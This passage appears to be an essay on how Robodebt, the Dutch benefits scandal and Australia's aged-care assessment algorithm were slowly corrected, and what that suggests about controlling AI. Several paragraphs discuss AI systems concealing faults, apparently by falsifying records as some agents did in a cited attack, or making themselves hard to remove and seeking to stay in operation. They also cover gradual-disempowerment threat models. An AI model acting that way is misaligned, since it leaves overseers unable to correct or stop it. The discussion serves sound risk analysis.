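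*Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper by Kulveit and colleagues, suggests why the problem might get worse. They argue that states, economies and cultures have stayed roughly in line with human interests partly because they need people. A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and it has to keep enough of them willing to cooperate. As AI replaces people in these roles, the state has less need to look after them, and explicit means of control such as voting may weaken too. Kulveit and colleagues think the resulting loss of human influence could be effectively irreversible.

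Kulveit and colleagues describe how institutions depend on people's cooperation. A compliance officer who objects that a debt makes no sense is a small example of this. Robodebt let the department raise debts without that officer's agreement. But the means of control that Kulveit and colleagues expect to weaken still worked in the end. Lawyers brought a case, and Labor promised a royal commission and won the 2022 election. The paper's argument is about AI that can take over most human work, and it also covers systems that run smoothly and please everyone while people lose their say. Robodebt illustrates one step of that argument but cannot show that the rest would follow.

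In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh makes a related distinction between decisive and accumulative risks. A decisive risk is a sudden catastrophe, such as a takeover by an uncontrollable superintelligence. An accumulative risk builds up from smaller harms that AI causes or aggravates, such as manipulation, surveillance, economic disruption and infringements of rights. These harms interact and wear down a society's resilience until another shock causes an irreversible collapse. On this account, a welfare scandal that looks nothing like a takeover still matters if it leaves people less willing to trust the authorities they would need in the next crisis.

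Slow correction is directly relevant to accumulation, because the number of harmful systems running at any time depends on how long each one lasts. In a steady state:

average number running = number introduced per year × average years before correction

If a government introduces one harmful system a year and takes four years to correct each, four will be running on average. If it introduces three a year and corrects each just as quickly, twelve will be running. To keep the number at four, it would have to correct each system in 16 months. These figures are invented, but they show how a tolerable delay could become serious as automation spreads. They do not show that the harms would combine in the way Kasirzadeh describes, and two scandals in two countries, both eventually corrected, are not much evidence that they would.

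### Both schemes did stop

The same dates support a more reassuring view. A legal aid body, some persistent journalists and a handful of politicians brought down schemes backed by national governments. The Australian government refunded the money and cancelled the debts, and the Dutch cabinet resigned. Once people with authority decided to stop the schemes, the software did not prevent them. Robodebt's program did not hide its method, argue against being shut down or copy itself to another department's computers, and Dutch officials replaced their model with other methods of choosing files without incident.

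On this view, the delays are evidence about how people behave. Officials withheld advice, judges deferred to the tax authority, and ministers did not want to give up savings they had announced. Governments behaved in these ways long before they had computers, and the Dutch courts would have upheld the same repayments if clerks had calculated them by hand. It would be odd to infer from this that humanity could not switch off a dangerous machine. The government also found it easy to disbelieve the victims, whereas ministers, bankers and generals would pay attention much sooner if a system threatened them.

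This is a strong reply to anyone who treats the scandals as previews of a loss of control. It is less convincing as reassurance about institutions in general, partly because we can only measure how long correction took in schemes that somebody exposed. The delays also did damage that refunds could not repair. The Royal Commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

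The two views mainly disagree about how soon a correction must come to count as in time. Correcting a flawed system takes three stages: someone discovers the fault, someone with authority decides to stop the system, and the decision takes effect. Lawyers saw Robodebt's fault before the scheme began, so the first stage caused no delay. The second stage took up almost all of the five years. The third took some months, but only for debts already raised.

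An AI system that resisted correction could lengthen the first and third stages. It might conceal the fault, as some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack tried to do when they looked for ways to falsify their records, or it might make itself hard to remove. Neither scandal indicates how likely that is, but both suggest that we shouldn't assume people will decide promptly in the second stage. Ministers could have ended Robodebt about as easily in 2019 as in 2017, although the bill for refunds had grown. If an AI system were gaining influence during a similar delay, people might lose the ability to stop it before they decided to.

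Services Australia had trouble freezing debts because the software was connected to other debts that the agency wanted to keep collecting. This is a mild example of how a system can become hard to stop even though it has no aim of surviving. An AI system that hospitals or payments depended on could be hard to remove for the same reason, and one that did seek to stay in operation could benefit from that dependence.

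### Unlawful cancellations after Robodebt

A government that had learned from Robodebt should at least respond faster next time. Australia had an early opportunity to do so with the Targeted Compliance Framework, which requires job seekers to complete set activities in return for income support. In 2022 parliament gave officials discretion over whether to cancel the payments of people who failed to complete these activities. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* investigates why the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations never implemented this change, which it had developed itself.

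From April 2022, the software went on automatically cancelling job seekers' payments unlawfully, and nobody noticed for 17 months. iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system* attributes the error partly to a mistaken assumption that the staff who drafted the law knew how the software worked. Outside lawyers found the error in September 2023 while advising on something else, two months after the Royal Commission had reported. The department took almost another ten months to pause the cancellations. IDM's *Automated Decisions Breached Law for Thousands* reports that 9,642 people were affected and that the department accepted all the recommendations and began paying compensation.

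Ten months is much less than five years, and the department stopped without waiting to lose in court, which is some evidence of learning. But ten months is also a long time to keep cancelling people's only income after a legal warning, and the department's own quality checks had missed the error entirely. Brookes (2026) reports in *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* that in October 2026 the department announced that some of the framework's most severe automated penalties would resume the following week, and promised software changes and better training. Advocates said it had not shown how it had dealt with the unfair and unlawful decisions.

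### The aged-care algorithm

A larger test began in November 2025, when the government introduced Support at Home, which pays for help so that older people can stay out of residential care. An assessor interviews the person and enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool. One algorithm then sets the person's funding level and another sets their priority in the queue. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* describes the funding algorithm as rules-based, so it applies rules that people wrote, as Robodebt's program did.

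Hindustan Times' *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening* explains that the designers based those rules on experts' estimates of how much support a person with a given set of answers would need. There is no public evidence that anyone took the ideal approach of assessing many people, recording the care each received and checking which levels produced good results. The eight levels range from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year, and an error of one level can cost someone between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year.

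An assessor who thinks the result is wrong cannot change it. The law requires an official to decide the funding level. According to an internal email in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), an assessment delegate formally makes that decision but must follow prescribed rules, which for Support at Home include the algorithm. According to the Hindustan Times article, the government went against expert advice when it removed the power to override results, and did so to treat thousands of people consistently. Consistency is a reasonable aim, since some assessors may be more generous than others, but it does not help someone whose condition the rules describe badly.

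About 800 people soon asked for a review. Aged Care Guide reported the outcome of 541 requests. Reviewers upheld 92 assessments and varied or set aside 132, people withdrew 215 requests, and another 102 had no legal standing. Reviewers therefore changed 59 per cent of the results they decided. People who expect to lose seldom ask for a review, so the rate for all assessments is probably much lower, though no one has published it. Aged Care Guide also reports evidence to a Senate hearing that nobody had trialled the algorithm before its introduction.

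In April 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, opened an investigation. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) supported it. He reported on 26 October. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* reports his view that the department had set up a legal framework without understanding important parts of it, and might still not understand them. He made ten recommendations, including a change in the law to let assessors override the result. According to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, which cites The Guardian, he also found that the department had not carried out the Royal Commission's recommendations on transparency. Its statements had given the impression that earlier trials and consultations covered the current tool, when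 they had covered older versions.

Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) points out that Anderson did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically right. It describes one complaint from a family whose mother had a progressive neurological disease and faced a wait of ten to eleven months, but a single complaint cannot show how often the tool fails. This is an important difference from Robodebt, where simple arithmetic shows why averaging produced false debts. The aged-care tool may be mostly accurate, but it resembles Robodebt in how the government introduced it, with little testing, little explanation and no easy way for an official to correct a mistake.

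Ministers replied that they had listened and acted, and promised to consider the Ombudsman's report carefully. They said an independent review of the assessments would appear in the first half of 2027. In mid-October, shortly before the Ombudsman reported, the government had announced a new process for reviewing results in exceptional circumstances. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), it should begin in January 2027, about 14 months after the tool's introduction. Anderson welcomed the new process but still wanted the law changed.

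He reported within a year of the tool's introduction, but that speed is not in itself a sign of progress, because his office had also reported on Robodebt's online system within a year of its launch. The content of his report is more encouraging. In 2017 the office mostly recommended repairs to Robodebt, not knowing that the scheme's legal basis was in doubt, while in 2026 it questioned the legal framework directly and asked parliament to change it. Ministers have also admitted that the assessments are not always right, which their predecessors took years to do.

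The opposition health spokeswoman, Anne Ruston, accused the government of ignoring the lessons of Robodebt, which her own side of politics had run. She had already introduced a bill to restore the assessors' discretion. According to HelloCare (2026), the bill would also require notices to explain how the tool was used, and would let people assessed since November 2025 seek reassessment. A campaign petition, *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, claims that the Senate has passed the bill and that the government is blocking it in the lower house. The petition is partisan, but the bill had evidently not become law by the end of October, when Anderson was still asking for such a change.

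Restoring the override would help only if assessors used it well. Dutch officials could approve any application the model selected, but many parents still lost their benefits over missing documents. An aged-care assessor who has just visited the person at home is much better placed to notice an error than those officials were.

### "Computer Says No" and the law in 2026

On 5 November 2026 the Centre for Public Integrity, an independent Australian research body, published *Computer Says No*, a report on automated decisions in government. *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* (2026), an account of the report by the Vietnamese news agency Tin Tức TTXVN, describes a warning that the government risks repeating Robodebt if it keeps using algorithms and AI without enough oversight or openness. It also reports that the aged-care tool, a leading example, has often underestimated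 what people need. That claim is stronger than the Ombudsman's, and supporting it would require the kind of clinical testing he did not carry out.

The centre makes eight recommendations, including compulsory audits, a public list of automated systems and an independent body with power to inspect them. Its executive director, Catherine Williams, says that people may not know whether an algorithm made a decision about them. In October 2025 the Information Commissioner's office looked at the websites of 23 agencies that have legal power to automate decisions. IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* reports that only four disclosed that they automated decisions and that none had published guidelines. One agency said it did not use AI without human oversight, although its online portal calculated fees automatically.

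The Royal Commission had recommended both this kind of openness and a consistent legal framework in July 2023. The Attorney-General's Department finished consulting the public on a framework in January 2025, but by November 2026 it had not announced when a draft would appear. By then, 40 months had passed since the Royal Commission's report, longer than the 31 months between the Ombudsman's first report on Robodebt and the end of averaging.

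Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill on 7 September 2026. OPAX, a site that tracks the Australian parliament, summarises it in *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), which is machine-written and may contain mistakes. According to the summary, agencies would have to assess the risks before automating a significant decision, tell the people affected and explain the result to them. Officials would have to be able to override high-risk systems. The bill would also create a public register and give the Ombudsman audit powers. The lower house was still considering it in November.

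Some of these provisions would have done little about Robodebt. Averaging was already unlawful, so a ban on unlawful automation would have added little, and a risk assessment written by the officials promoting the scheme might have been as misleading as their advice to Cabinet. An explanation on each debt notice could have helped more. A casual worker who read that the department had assumed she earned the same amount every fortnight would have seen the mistake at once, and so would her lawyer. An external audit could have found the same mistake without a complaint from her.

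Carney, in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, has similarly mixed views on the legal changes since the inquiry. He thinks they protect individuals better and might help with some systemic harms, though their effect on those harms is untested. But he thinks they do little about the more powerful structural reasons why governments take such risks with automated decisions.
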